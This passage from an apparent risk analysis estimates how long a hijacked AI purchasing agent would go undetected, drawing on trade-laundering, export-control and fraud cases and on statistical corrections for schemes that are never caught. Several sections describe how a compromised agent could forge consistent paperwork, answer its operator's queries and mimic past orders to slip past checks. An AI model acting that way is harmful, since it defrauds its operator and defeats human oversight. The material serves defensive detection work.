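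When the investigators asked why strangers were paying, the exporters' representatives couldn't explain it. The New Zealand banks had invoices that appeared to justify the payments, but these were for ceramic tiles sold to a company in Eastern Europe. They carried the signature of a manager who, as far as the investigators could establish, had never worked for the exporter. The investigators concluded that criminals were buying fruit with dirty money and reselling it in another country for clean money.

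The exporter knew it had sold fruit, and the bank had a document that listed tiles. Either could have exposed the scheme by showing its papers to the other. Every trace in the table that depends on records held by two parties can be missed in the same way if nobody compares them.

A compromised agent would make the comparison harder. If it handled the exporter's correspondence, it could send the bank the tile invoice from the company's real email address and answer any follow-up questions.

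### Thirteen years of electronic parts

In January 2024 US prosecutors charged four Chinese nationals with conspiring to smuggle American electronic components to Iran. According to the charges, which FATF summarises, the scheme began by May 2007 and continued until at least July 2020. Front companies in China ordered parts with both civilian and military uses, such as components for drones and missiles. They told the American suppliers the parts would stay in China, but the parts went to companies with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and defence ministry.

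The charges cover those 13 years, but FATF doesn't report when investigators first recognised the scheme, so the detection delay could be much shorter. Even so, the case shows that a deceived supplier may have little evidence of the deception. FATF mentions no missing goods or unpaid bills. The suppliers' paperwork conflicted with the record of the onward shipment from China, which the suppliers had no ordinary reason to see.

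### Does a victim notice sooner?

Laundering through trade usually has no victim who complains, as FATF and Egmont Group point out, because both sides want the trade to continue. The bicycle maker, by contrast, never agreed to the scheme, is losing money, and employs people to find out where money went. This difference suggests that the FATF and Egmont Group cases exaggerate how long a compromised agent would go unnoticed.

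Theft through an overpriced order, a phantom shipment or a payment to the wrong account leaves the operator poorer, and sooner or later the shortfall appears in its budget, its warehouse or a supplier's complaint. Frauds against companies are therefore a better comparison for these schemes than money-laundering cases.

But an outsider may instead want to use the agent as cover. The New Zealand exporters sold their fruit and received their money. A bicycle maker whose agent resold carbon fibre to a front company at a small profit would look slightly more successful. Nothing would be missing, so the operator would have little more reason to investigate than the willing firms in FATF's cases. The threat of prosecution gives the operator some reason only if it already suspects that something is wrong.

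Honest companies sometimes notice such schemes. In Germany, a car manufacturer told the financial intelligence unit that unknown companies in various countries were paying for one of its sales partners. A second manufacturer reported the same about another partner, which turned out to have the same owner. By then, the unknown payers had transferred more than €50 million for the first partner and more than €30 million for the second, even though German law requires traders in goods to report suspicious transactions and the payers' names appeared on the manufacturers' bank statements.

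The same compromised agent could therefore take much longer to detect if the outsider is using the operator as cover than if the outsider is stealing from it. Schemes that use the operator as cover will probably last longer, and loss before containment will understate their harm because the operator loses little until the authorities intervene.

### Which warning signs carry over

FATF and Egmont Group's *Trade-Based Money Laundering* (2021) lists 35 risk indicators, which are signs that should prompt a closer look but don't prove anything. FATF's 2025 report on sanctions evasion lists 78, with considerable overlap. Most indicators are designed for cases where the company under examination might be the criminal. The next table sorts the main ones by whether they still work when the company is honest and only its agent is compromised.

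| Indicator | Does it carry over? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price far from the market or from past orders | Yes | The operator has its own price history |
| Illogical route, or a late change of destination | Yes | The carrier and forwarder keep their own records |
| Payee who isn't the supplier, or a late change of account | Yes | The bank statement shows where the money went |
| Conflict between contract, invoice, goods and payment | Yes | The operator can compare all four |
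| Amounts just below a threshold | Yes | The relevant threshold becomes the operator's own approval limit |
| Trade outside the company's usual business | Partly | An agent legitimately tries new suppliers, and an outsider can keep to familiar goods |
| Owner who is evasive or insists on secrecy | No | The owner is honest and doesn't know |
| Shell-company profile: no staff, no website, shared address | No | The operator is a real business |

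Twelve of the 35 indicators in the 2021 list describe the structure of the company itself, such as nominee directors or a missing payroll. A bank that relies on them would find nothing wrong with the bicycle maker, and so would not flag its agent either. The operator can still use them to check the suppliers that its agent selects. For example, the operator should call before sending €45,000 to a front company that opened in September and has no website.

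FATF and the Egmont Group warn that private companies can't observe every indicator, because some require customs data or market prices from outside the company. This is less of a problem for an operator examining its own agent than for a bank, because the operator has its own customs declarations and past prices.

When a company's owners are honest, a bank's question about an odd payment could also end the scheme within hours, because the finance director will want to investigate, whereas a launderer would have a story ready. This works only if the question reaches the finance director and not an inbox that the agent answers.

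### AI agents in FATF's forecasts

FATF's fullest treatment of AI is *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a "horizon scan", or survey of emerging risks. When FATF (2025) announced the scan in October 2025, it named AI agents among the technologies that criminals can exploit. But the cases in the scan are mostly about deepfakes, which are synthetic video, images or audio that imitate real people.

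In the best documented case, criminals staged a video conference with deepfakes of senior executives and persuaded a firm's finance chief to transfer $25 million. Authorities froze part of the money. In other cases, criminals combined stolen identity documents into false identities and opened bank accounts with them, or used deepfakes of news presenters to promote a fraudulent share offering. People made the payments in these frauds, and criminals used AI to deceive them.

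The scan also includes an attack, described by the European police agency Europol, that does exploit an AI system's own mistakes. AI coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. Attackers watch for a made-up name that keeps recurring, publish a malicious package under that name, and wait for programmers to install it. This attack could compromise a purchasing agent through the people who build it, but Europol doesn't connect the attack with purchasing or payments.

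Autonomous agents appear under the heading "potential risks". FATF expects that criminals could run whole laundering operations through agents that look for weak points and reroute payments to avoid scrutiny. It then sketches four scenarios:

- AI systems produce false invoices and other paperwork to make the movement of stolen money look like real business.
- A professional launderer's agents make online purchases, deposits and small transfers when the risk of detection is lowest.
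- Agents recruit and manage people who lend out their bank accounts, then move millions of dollars a month through online gambling.
- An agent advises a sanctions evader on the countries and company structures with the weakest controls.

FATF says several of the scenarios come from real cases but doesn't say which, and it gives no places, dates or investigations for any of them. The scenarios are therefore weak evidence that such agents were already operating in 2025. FATF's own June 2025 report on sanctions evasion says the evidence on AI is too new to support conclusions. The scan calls it "conceivable" that AI could forge trade documents, complete with fake suppliers, catalogues and correspondence.

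In all four scenarios the agents belong to the criminals, so none covers the danger for the bicycle maker, which is a hijacked company agent. The forecasts are also more than a year old, and attackers have since used AI agents to break into company networks, as in the ARTEX intrusions. It is now hard to doubt that an agent could carry out the individual steps in these scenarios, but it is still unclear how often launderers use one.

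FATF expects launderers to train AI on ordinary payroll and trade payments so that their transfers resemble legitimate ones. This seems more worrying for hijacked agents than for the criminals' own agents, because an outsider who takes over the bicycle maker's agent can skip much of that work. The agent already has years of genuine orders to imitate, and the bank already regards its payments as normal.

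Easy forgery would also weaken some of the traces in the table. If AI can produce a consistent quote, invoice, packing list and bill of lading for levers that don't exist, comparing the documents won't expose the fraud. The operator would have to ask the carrier directly whether it has the container, or wait for the warehouse worker to count the levers.

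## How long past schemes ran before they were caught

Most of the schemes a compromised agent could run leave a conflicting record within weeks, but the record only helps once somebody reads it. Penalty notices, court papers and surveys of investigators show how long people ran such schemes before they were caught. The published figures range from two weeks to many years, partly because the schemes differ and the sources record different dates.

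### Four dates in the Unicat case

To work out from an enforcement record how long a scheme ran before it was caught, a reader needs to know when the first violation happened, when the scheme was discovered and who discovered it. Most records also give the date of the penalty, which is the easiest date to find but the least useful for this purpose.

Unicat, a Texas company that sells catalysts to refineries and steel mills, illegally supplied customers in Iran for years. The settlement notice from the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC, 2025), which enforces American sanctions, gives an unusually full chronology.

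| Date | Event | Months since first violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2016 | First listed violation | 0 |
| July 2018 | A supply chain manager sends the chief executive extracts on the US embargo and asks how to proceed | 21 |
| December 2018 | The board has the Iranian business on its agenda and lets it continue | 26 |
| February 2021 | Last listed sale to Iran | 52 |
| July 2021 | A new chief executive discovers the sales on a first visit to headquarters | 57 |
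| August 2021 | Unicat's lawyers report the sales to the authorities | 58 |
| June 2025 | OFAC announces the penalty | 104 |

The scheme ran for 57 months before someone stopped it. The investigation and settlement took almost four years after the discovery, so measuring to the penalty would give 104 months.

The new chief executive came with a change of ownership. According to the law firm Freshfields, the private equity firm White Deer bought Unicat in September 2020, about ten months before the visit. Although White Deer had strong reason to examine its new company, it took most of a year to find the sales.

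Who discovered the scheme matters because several people at Unicat already knew about it, including the old chief executive, who directed the sales. The board could have stopped the sales in December 2018, so under a strict reading of the definition, detection took at most 26 months, and the remaining time was a failure to act. The bicycle maker's finance director has no such reason to ignore a hijacked agent, so 21 or 26 months is a fairer comparison than 57.

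Unicat's violations were also rare. OFAC lists 14, or roughly one every four months, worth about $2.6 million in total. A check on individual transactions therefore had few chances to catch a violation.

### Charges can come years after discovery

*What the Enforcement Record Says About 'Timely' Disclosure* (Gaskin, 2026) reviewed nearly two dozen US actions against companies, several of them about bribery. Nine companies received credit for promptly reporting their own misconduct, but only two of those records show how long the company took to report. One reported within three months of identifying possible misconduct, and the other within two weeks of its board learning of the problem.

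The date when a company reports misconduct is a poor substitute for the date when it discovered the misconduct. Gaskin describes a chemicals company, Albemarle, that waited more than nine months after confirming misconduct to report it.

The date of criminal charges can be an even worse measure of when a scheme was discovered. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, three people tried to buy AI servers for China in the name of companies in Thailand. In October 2023 they ordered 750 servers for about $170 million. In January 2024 the seller noticed that a person they had added to an email thread ran a company based in China, and that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chipmaker then couldn't verify the Thai customer, and the sale collapsed. Discovery took about three months, but prosecutors didn't file charges until March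 2026, 29 months after the order, so using the date of the charges would overstate the delay almost tenfold.

### Outsiders and insiders at the same company

The Daily Signal, citing the complaint, reports that the server maker Super Micro and the chipmaker Nvidia tipped off the authorities about the Thai orders. People connected with Super Micro allegedly began a much larger scheme of their own around October 2023, the month of the first Thai order. That start date comes from the indictment, as summarised in China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

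The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a co-founder, a manager in Taiwan and an outside broker arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The buyer claimed the servers were for its own use, but a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and they went on to China. When the manufacturer's compliance team inspected the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, it found thousands of non-working replicas.

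The team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. In December 2025, on the eve of a US Commerce Department inspection, a camera filmed the broker and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Prosecutors brought charges in March 2026. The broker has pleaded guilty, the co-founder denies the charges and the company isn't a defendant, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

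If the allegations are true, the checks stopped an order from outsiders within three months but missed a scheme that insiders ran for about two years. Part of the difference is that the outsiders were careless, but the insiders also knew what the compliance team would ask for and could prepare false documents in advance. A compromised purchasing agent is in a similar position because it writes the paperwork that the operator later checks. The agent can't stage a warehouse, but an outsider's front company might.

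### Caught in February, stopped in May

A smaller chip case shows how far containment can lag behind detection. Alan Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas (*U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*). Hsu and his company, Hao Global, have pleaded guilty.

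The Wire China reconstructed the events from court papers. Hsu told the seller, Lenovo, that the first batch was for a customer in the United States, and it reached Hong Kong without trouble. Export-control agents detained the second batch in Atlanta in February 2025, about four months after the scheme began.

The smugglers then changed their route. They sent chips to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and then exported the chips as "adapters". In early May, agents received information about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse and sent an undercover officer two days later. The agents removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and paid a $1 million ransom to get them back. Agents ended the operation on 28 May, more than three months after the Atlanta seizure.

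An operator that blocks one wrong payment but leaves the false note in its agent's memory would make the same mistake.

### Eleven enforcement cases

Four further cases widen the comparison:

- The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) concerns Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, dates the alleged conduct to 2023 and 2024.
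- The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes Janford Realtor, a Florida company that allegedly bought chips for China and never took part in a property deal. The charges include money laundering.
- OFAC (2024) settled with Aiotec, a German company that conspired to have an Australian plastics plant supplied to Iran.
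- Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 AI servers, of which 74 allegedly entered China, according to EconoTimes.

The table combines these with the cases above and three from FATF's reports. It favours recent cases in which goods crossed a border and the authorities published at least a start date, a trigger or a value, so it isn't a random sample. Six of the 11 rows are AI chip cases because prosecutors have announced so many since 2025. For scale, The Volkov Law Group's *Trade Enforcement* counts 14 OFAC cases and 41 Justice Department cases on sanctions and export controls in 2025. Blank cells mean the information is unknown. Many of the chip cases are still allegations.

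| Case | First act | Discovery | What exposed it | Value | Charge, plea or penalty | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electronic parts to Iran | May 2007 | | | | January 2024 | FATF |
| Aiotec, plastics plant to Iran | 2015 | | | | December 2024 | OFAC |
| Unicat, catalysts to Iran and Venezuela | October 2016 | July 2021 | New chief executive's visit after a takeover | $2.6 million | June 2025 | OFAC |
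| Inverters from the United Arab Emirates | 2021 | Before export | Licensing officials saw conflicting papers | $25,000 | | FATF |
| EarthMade, servers to China | 2023 | | | Over $300 million | September 2026 | Kovar |
| Servers ordered in the name of Thai companies | October 2023 | January 2024 | Seller's compliance review | $170 million | March 2026 | Department of Justice |
| Super Micro insiders, servers to China | October 2023 | | | $2.5 billion | March 2026 | U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York |
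| Janford Realtor, chips to China | October 2024 | | | $3.9 million in transfers | November 2025 | Department of Justice |
| Hao Global, chips to China | October 2024 | February 2025 | Agents detained a shipment | At least $160 million | October 2025 | The Wire China |
| Servers from Taiwan to China | | | | | August 2026 | EconoTimes |
| New Zealand fruit exporters, trade-based laundering | | | Reports about unknown payers | $1.5 million | | FATF and Egmont Group |

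Only three rows give a delay in months: 57 for Unicat, four for Hao Global and three for the Thai orders. That is too few to support a median. In the two short cases, someone outside the scheme examined the customer or the cargo while a deal was in progress. At Unicat, by contrast, the people who knew either took part in the sales or let them continue.

The blanks probably aren't random, because prosecutors have little reason to publish how they first learned of a scheme and may want to protect an informant. The evidence on trade-based laundering is especially thin. The payments to the fruit exporters continued for 18 months, but without a discovery date we can't tell how long the scheme took to detect.

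### Limitation periods hide old violations

Authorities can't punish an act after its limitation period has expired. The period for violations of US sanctions was five years until April 2024, when Congress extended it to ten. It is five years for most other federal crimes.

These limits remove some long schemes from the record and make others look shorter. Suppose the bicycle maker's agent had diverted carbon fibre from 2010 until it was caught in 2022. An authority with a five-year limit could penalise only the shipments since 2017, so a reader of its penalty notice might think the scheme lasted five years instead of 12.

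Unicat agreed to "toll" the limitation period, pausing it while OFAC investigated. Without that agreement, the first listed violation would have become too old to punish in October 2021, two months after Unicat reported it. That violation came almost exactly five years before the report, so the list may leave out earlier ones because of a five-year limit. But the first listed violation may also be the actual first, since Unicat signed its first distribution agreement for Iran in August 2016.

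Conspiracy charges can reach further back because the limitations period normally starts with the conspirators' last act. Prosecutors could therefore include conduct from 2007 when they brought charges over the electronic parts scheme in 2024.

### A median of 12 months for company fraud

Company fraud provides many more cases, and in these the victim loses money. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, studies "occupational fraud", in which people steal from the organisation they work for. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (ACFE, 2026) is based on an online survey, run from July to September 2025, that asked investigators to describe the largest case each had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the investigator had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use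 2,402 of them.

The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. The types closest to what a purchasing agent could do have similar durations.

| Type of fraud | What a compromised agent might do | Median duration | Median loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing schemes | Pay a front company's inflated or false invoices | 14 months | $90,000 |
| Check and payment tampering | Send a supplier's payment to another account | 13 months | $114,000 |
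| Theft of goods and other noncash assets | Send brake levers to the outsider's address | 12 months | $75,000 |
| Corruption | Favour a supplier that pays the outsider a kickback | 12 months | $150,000 |

Long frauds cost far more than short ones:

| Duration | Share of cases | Median loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 6 months | 33 percent | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23 percent | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9 percent | $150,000 |
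| 19–24 months | 13 percent | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9 percent | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4 percent | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4 percent | $800,000 |
| Over 60 months | 5 percent | $1,115,000 |

Investigators had caught 91 percent of these frauds within four years, so the 90th percentile for duration is a little under four years. If every case caused the median loss for cases of similar length, the 13 percent that lasted more than three years would account for 53 percent of all losses, and the third that ended within six months would account for 7 percent.

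Senior people steal faster than ordinary employees and also last longer. According to ACFE, frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of eight months and cost $6,300 a month, while those by owners and executives lasted 23 months and cost $20,700 a month. A small fraud therefore won't necessarily grow into a million-dollar fraud if it runs for five years. At the employees' rate, five years of theft would cost $378,000, about a third of the median loss for frauds that long.

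### The largest case is not a typical case

ACFE's method over-represents long frauds, because losses grow with time and each investigator reports only their largest case. This bias is severe for the 29 percent of investigators who had handled more than 20 cases in the previous two years, and milder for the 41 percent who had handled five or fewer.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every fraud has the same constant chance of discovery each month, that all frauds cost the same per month, and that the average fraud lasts m months. If an investigator handles k cases, the largest is also the longest, and its median duration is

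t = −m × ln(1 − 0.5^(1/k))

This gives 0.69m for a single case, 2.04m for the largest of five and 3.38m for the largest of 20. A typical fraud would last about four months if ACFE's median of 12 months described the largest of five, and about two and a half months if it described the largest of 20.

The actual correction is probably smaller, because a senior thief can cause the largest loss in a short time, but 12 months is still likely too long for the typical detected fraud. Including undetected frauds would make the typical duration longer, but the survey contains none of them.

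### Two weeks for a computer intrusion

Detection times in computer security are much shorter. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities and earn money for their government.

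Company fraud takes about 26 times as long to detect as the median intrusion, and differences in how the two are measured can't explain the gap. Mandiant counts from the break-in, while ACFE counts from the first fraudulent act. If Mandiant also counted from the first harmful act, its figure could only get shorter, which would widen the gap.

The attackers' aims explain more of the difference in how long schemes ran. A ransomware gang locks a company's files and then announces itself, because it can't collect a ransom in secret. Spies and dishonest employees want to stay unnoticed. Spies also hide in devices such as routers, which usually lack the monitoring software found on ordinary computers.

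The two organisations' cases also involve different kinds of victims. Companies hire Mandiant for serious intrusions, and they often already have security staff and software looking for attackers. In 52 percent of the 2025 investigations, the victim organisation found the first evidence of the attack itself. Detecting company fraud depends much more on tips, which brought 43 percent of ACFE's cases to light.

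Enforcement cases can last longer than either because a company that profits from an illegal sale has no loss to investigate. ACFE's data suggest that schemes run longer when discovery depends on the authorities. Frauds discovered through a notification from law enforcement had run for a median of 24 months, twice the overall median.

Missing logs can hide the start of an intrusion, just as limitation periods hide old violations. Kutscher describes a hidden access program, BRICKSTORM, that stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so they can't find out how the attackers got in. Two-thirds of the frauds in ACFE's data lasted more than six months, so an operator that deletes its agent's logs after 90 days could easily lose the document that compromised the agent.

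### Which cases does a compromised agent resemble?

The best past scheme to compare against depends on what the outsider does with the agent. The last column of the table is a judgment about how a compromised agent would differ from the recorded cases.

| Scheme | Closest recorded group | Recorded delay | Likely difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emptying a funded wallet | Intrusions for quick profit | Median 14 days | Shorter |
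| Redirecting a supplier's payments | Payment tampering | Median 13 months | Shorter |
| Diverting goods | Theft of noncash assets | Median 12 months | Shorter if the factory needs the goods |
| Buying overpriced goods from a front company | Billing schemes | Median 14 months | Similar or longer |
| Passing on prices and contracts | Espionage | Median 122 days | Unclear |
| Using the operator as cover | Sanctions and export-control cases | 3, 4 and 57 months in three cases | Often longer |

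Detection time is easiest to estimate for an emptied wallet. The agent's next purchase will fail for lack of funds, so the operator may notice within hours, although the money will already be gone.

A redirected payment resembles payment tampering, but it seems unlikely to go unnoticed for 13 months if the operator owes the money to a real supplier, which will soon ask for it. A dishonest employee can avoid this by inventing a payment that nobody expects. An agent could do that too, but the scheme would then be closer to billing fraud. Similarly, workers on the assembly line will soon notice if the levers are diverted, while the loss of surplus stock might go unnoticed until the next stocktake.

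Overpriced orders are more worrying because they pass the three-way match. ACFE's 14 months seems a reasonable starting point for estimating how long they would go undetected. ACFE's cases involve fraud by people, not software, but the agent, like an employee, has valid access and knows the approval limits.

The agent would be harder to catch than the employee in one respect. In ACFE's study, 84 percent of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign, such as unusual spending or a refusal to take holidays. An agent would show neither of these. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, so their tips led to about a quarter of all detections. Without those tips, and with every other route to detection working at the same constant rate, the median time to detection would rise from 12 months to about 16. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a warehouse worker could still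 report a strange supplier.

How long a compromised agent goes undetected may depend as much on its authority as on its behaviour. An agent that can only place orders is comparable to the ordinary employees in ACFE's study, whose frauds lasted eight months. If it also approves suppliers and checks invoices, it has powers that most companies reserve for managers, whose frauds lasted 14 months. The study can't show that authority caused the longer delay, but people who control more of the records can plausibly hide a theft for longer.

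Like a hijacked agent, North Korean IT workers hired under false identities log in with valid credentials and do at least some of the work their employer expects, while serving someone else. A background check or video call can expose a false identity, but identity checks would not catch a hijacked agent, because it really is the agent the operator installed. The median of 122 days may therefore underestimate how long an agent controlled by a patient outsider would go undetected.

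If the outsider uses the operator as cover, the bicycle maker would be more like Lenovo, which says that Hsu deceived it with false paperwork, than like Unicat, whose managers chose to break the law. Lenovo received its money, so it had no unpaid bill to investigate, and export-control agents exposed the scheme. A deceived company can still be punished. OFAC's *UniControl, Inc. Settles Potential Civil Liability for Apparent Violations* (2021) describes a manufacturer in Ohio that paid $216,464 after it missed several warning signs and sent 19 shipments to European firms that intended them for Iran.

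Unicat's supply chain manager recognised the problem from an ordinary order, 21 months after the first violation. An honest manager at the bicycle maker who saw such an order would probably raise the alarm at once, but may never see the order or the correspondence with the freight forwarder if the agent handles both.

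## Correcting for schemes that are never caught

The fraud examiners' median delay of 12 months covers only frauds that somebody caught. It understates the delay for all frauds by an amount that depends on how many stay hidden, and researchers can estimate that number only indirectly.

### One scheme in six

Suppose outsiders compromise 600 purchasing agents, and the operators eventually catch a third of the schemes, or 200. If the operators catch half of those 200 within 12 months, they catch 100 of the 600 in that time, or one in six. Someone who reads only the case records would think the operators catch half within 12 months, because the records include only the schemes that were caught.

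share of all schemes caught within a year = share ever caught × share of caught schemes that took a year or less = 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that one third of frauds at large American companies are ever caught. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 24 to 45 percent, so the share caught within a year could be between 12 and 22.5 percent.

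After this correction, the median delay is undefined because the operators never catch half of the 600 schemes. An operator can still estimate the share it would catch within 30 days or a year, which is another reason to prefer that measure.

The calculation is crude because it takes the durations from people who stole from their employers and the hidden share from companies that misled their shareholders. It also treats all 400 uncaught schemes alike, although some probably end early, for example because the operator happens to replace the agent.

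### Which way each distortion pushes

Hidden schemes are the largest problem with case records, but there are several others.

| Distortion | Effect on the record | Estimated delay is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schemes never caught | They are missing | Too short |
| Schemes still running | Recent schemes appear only if someone caught them quickly | Too short |
| Limitation periods | Penalty notices leave out the oldest acts | Too short |
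| Missing early evidence | The official start is the first act that investigators can prove | Too short |
| Investigators report their largest case | Long schemes are over-represented | Too long |
| Prosecutors choose cases they can win | Depends on which cases they drop | Either |

Suppose two schemes begin in January 2026, one lasting three months and the other five years. A survey in December 2026 can include only the short one. Researchers could avoid this by studying only schemes that began ten years ago, but then they would be measuring how well companies' old controls worked.

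Limitation periods can also create false trends. Now that American authorities can punish sanctions violations from the past ten years instead of five, schemes in future penalty notices will probably look longer, even if detection has not slowed.

The effect of prosecutors' choices is harder to predict. Bauer and Bromley (2019), in *Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations*, found that EU countries differ in the priority and resources they give to enforcement, and that prosecutors have trouble proving that a suspect knew about the offence. A long scheme may leave years of incriminating emails, which make the case easier to prove. But if the scheme runs through front companies in several countries, a prosecutor with a small budget may drop the case.

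### Counting the schemes that are still running

If researchers know about the uncaught schemes, they can correct for them fairly easily. Assume the hazard rate is constant, so that a scheme is as likely to be caught in its first month as in its fiftieth. The best estimate is then

hazard rate = number of schemes caught ÷ total time that all schemes ran, caught or not

Suppose researchers watch ten schemes for a year. The operators catch six of them, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 11 months, and four are still running at the end. The six caught schemes ran for 30 months in total and the other four for 48, so the hazard rate is 6 ÷ 78, or about 7.7 percent a month. The average delay is 1 ÷ 0.077, or 13 months. Averaging only the six caught schemes would give five months.

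The four uncaught schemes matter because the operators missed a chance to catch them in each month they ran. Outside an experiment, nobody has a list of the schemes still running, so an operator can use this formula for test transactions it planted, but not for real fraud.

### When the hazard rate isn't constant

The assumption of a constant rate fails when some schemes are much easier to catch than others. Suppose half of all schemes have a 20 percent chance of being caught each month, and the other half have a 1 percent chance. Operators would catch 52 percent of them in the first year. The table compares later detections with those a constant rate would predict from that first year.

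| Time since the start | Actually caught | Predicted by a constant rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 52 percent | 52 percent |
| 2 years | 60 percent | 77 percent |
| 5 years | 73 percent | 98 percent |

The average chance of catching a running scheme falls from 10.5 percent a month at the start to 2.4 percent after a year because the easy schemes are mostly gone by then, not because any scheme has become better hidden. For the bicycle maker, a payment diverted from a real supplier might be an easy scheme to catch and a small markup on brake levers a hard one. Someone who assumed a constant detection rate would then badly underestimate how many markups survive for years.

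Galano and García Oré (2026), in *Probability of Cartel Detection*, tested the assumption on 44 Peruvian cartels, which are groups of rival companies that secretly fix prices or divide up customers. They fitted a curve in which the hazard rate can rise or fall with a cartel's age:

hazard rate ∝ age^(α − 1)

If α is 1, the detection rate stays constant as a cartel ages, and if α is below 1, the rate falls. Galano and García Oré estimated α at 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.03. At 0.81, a four-year-old cartel would be about 23 percent less likely to be caught in the next month than a one-year-old cartel. They kept the constant rate because the interval includes 1. That choice is defensible, but 44 cases are too few to rule out a substantial decline.

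The hazard rate can also jump. If only an annual stocktake can reveal a scheme, the bicycle maker's chance of catching it is close to zero for most of the year and high on the day of the stocktake.

### The frauds that Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed

To estimate how much fraud stays hidden, researchers need a situation in which almost all of it comes out. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found one in the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large American public companies. After the scandal at its client Enron in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors became suspicious of those companies.

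Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their estimate depends on two assumptions: that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of their fraud. Then

share normally caught = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate at former Andersen clients

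The result was 29 percent for frauds that auditors exposed and 34 percent for restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts. Dyck and colleagues left out restatements that only fixed simple clerical errors. Pooling the two groups gave the estimate of a third. Broader measures, which include misconduct that a new auditor would be less likely to find, gave 47 and 52 percent.

The first assumption holds up fairly well. Before 2001, Andersen's clients had no more detected fraud than other companies, and they didn't score worse on statistical measures of suspicious accounts. In 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups again had similar rates of detected fraud. This later similarity also suggests that the scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only exposed them earlier, the former Andersen clients should have had noticeably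 fewer left to find.

The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, since even suspicious auditors miss things. The true share caught is therefore probably below a third.

The main weakness is that auditors exposed only 21 frauds. The published ratio implies that seven were at former Andersen clients and 14 at the other companies. If auditors had exposed two fewer at the former Andersen clients, the estimate would have risen from 29 to 41 percent. There were 168 restatements, but a restatement doesn't prove fraud, and even the fraud cases were settled out of court without a finding of intent.

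The frauds also differ from a hijacked purchasing agent. Managers were deceiving shareholders, and they often controlled the accounts that would have exposed them. A compromised agent that writes the operator's records has some of the same control, but it lacks a manager's authority to stop the finance director from asking questions.

### Can caught cartels reveal the hidden ones?

A cartel's customers receive their goods but pay too much for them, like a bicycle maker whose agent buys overpriced levers. Economists have studied for decades how often authorities catch cartels, usually by inferring the rate from how long the caught ones lasted.

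The cartels caught in Peru lasted 3.5 years on average. Galano and García Oré used the cartels' durations to estimate a hazard rate of 0.0008 a day, or a 25 percent chance of detection a year, with a range of 18 to 31 percent. They report that studies of the United States, the European Union and Spain using the same method found between 11 and 17 percent.

The method gives a high chance of detection whenever cartels are short-lived, whatever the reason, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Peru's authority is better at its job. When Galano and García Oré split their cases by the law in force, they estimated a 61 percent chance of detection per year under Peru's first competition law and 17 percent under the one that replaced it in 2008. The authority may have become worse at catching cartels, or it may have begun to uncover older and more stable ones because the newer law made it safer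 for members to confess.

Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, found a deeper problem. Cartels also collapse on their own, for example when a member cheats. The durations of caught cartels reveal how often cartels end, but not how often the authorities end them. Suppose 15 percent of cartels end each year, and the chance of discovery is the same whether a cartel is active or has just collapsed. By Harrington and Wei's formula, all of these combinations would produce the same durations:

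| Yearly chance of discovery | Yearly chance of collapse | Cartels never caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 percent | 0 percent | None |
| 10 percent | 6 percent | 33 percent |
| 5 percent | 11 percent | 67 percent |
| 1 percent | 14 percent | 93 percent |

Estimates like Peru's 25 percent are therefore upper limits on the chance of discovery, and they can't show how many cartels escape.

Harrington and Wei also found that caught cartels last as long on average as uncaught ones if all cartels face the same risks. If some cartels are easier to discover than others, the caught ones last less time on average. If some are more likely to collapse, the caught ones last longer on average, because unstable cartels disappear before anyone finds them. In most of their simulations, using caught cartels to estimate average duration gave an error below 20 percent.

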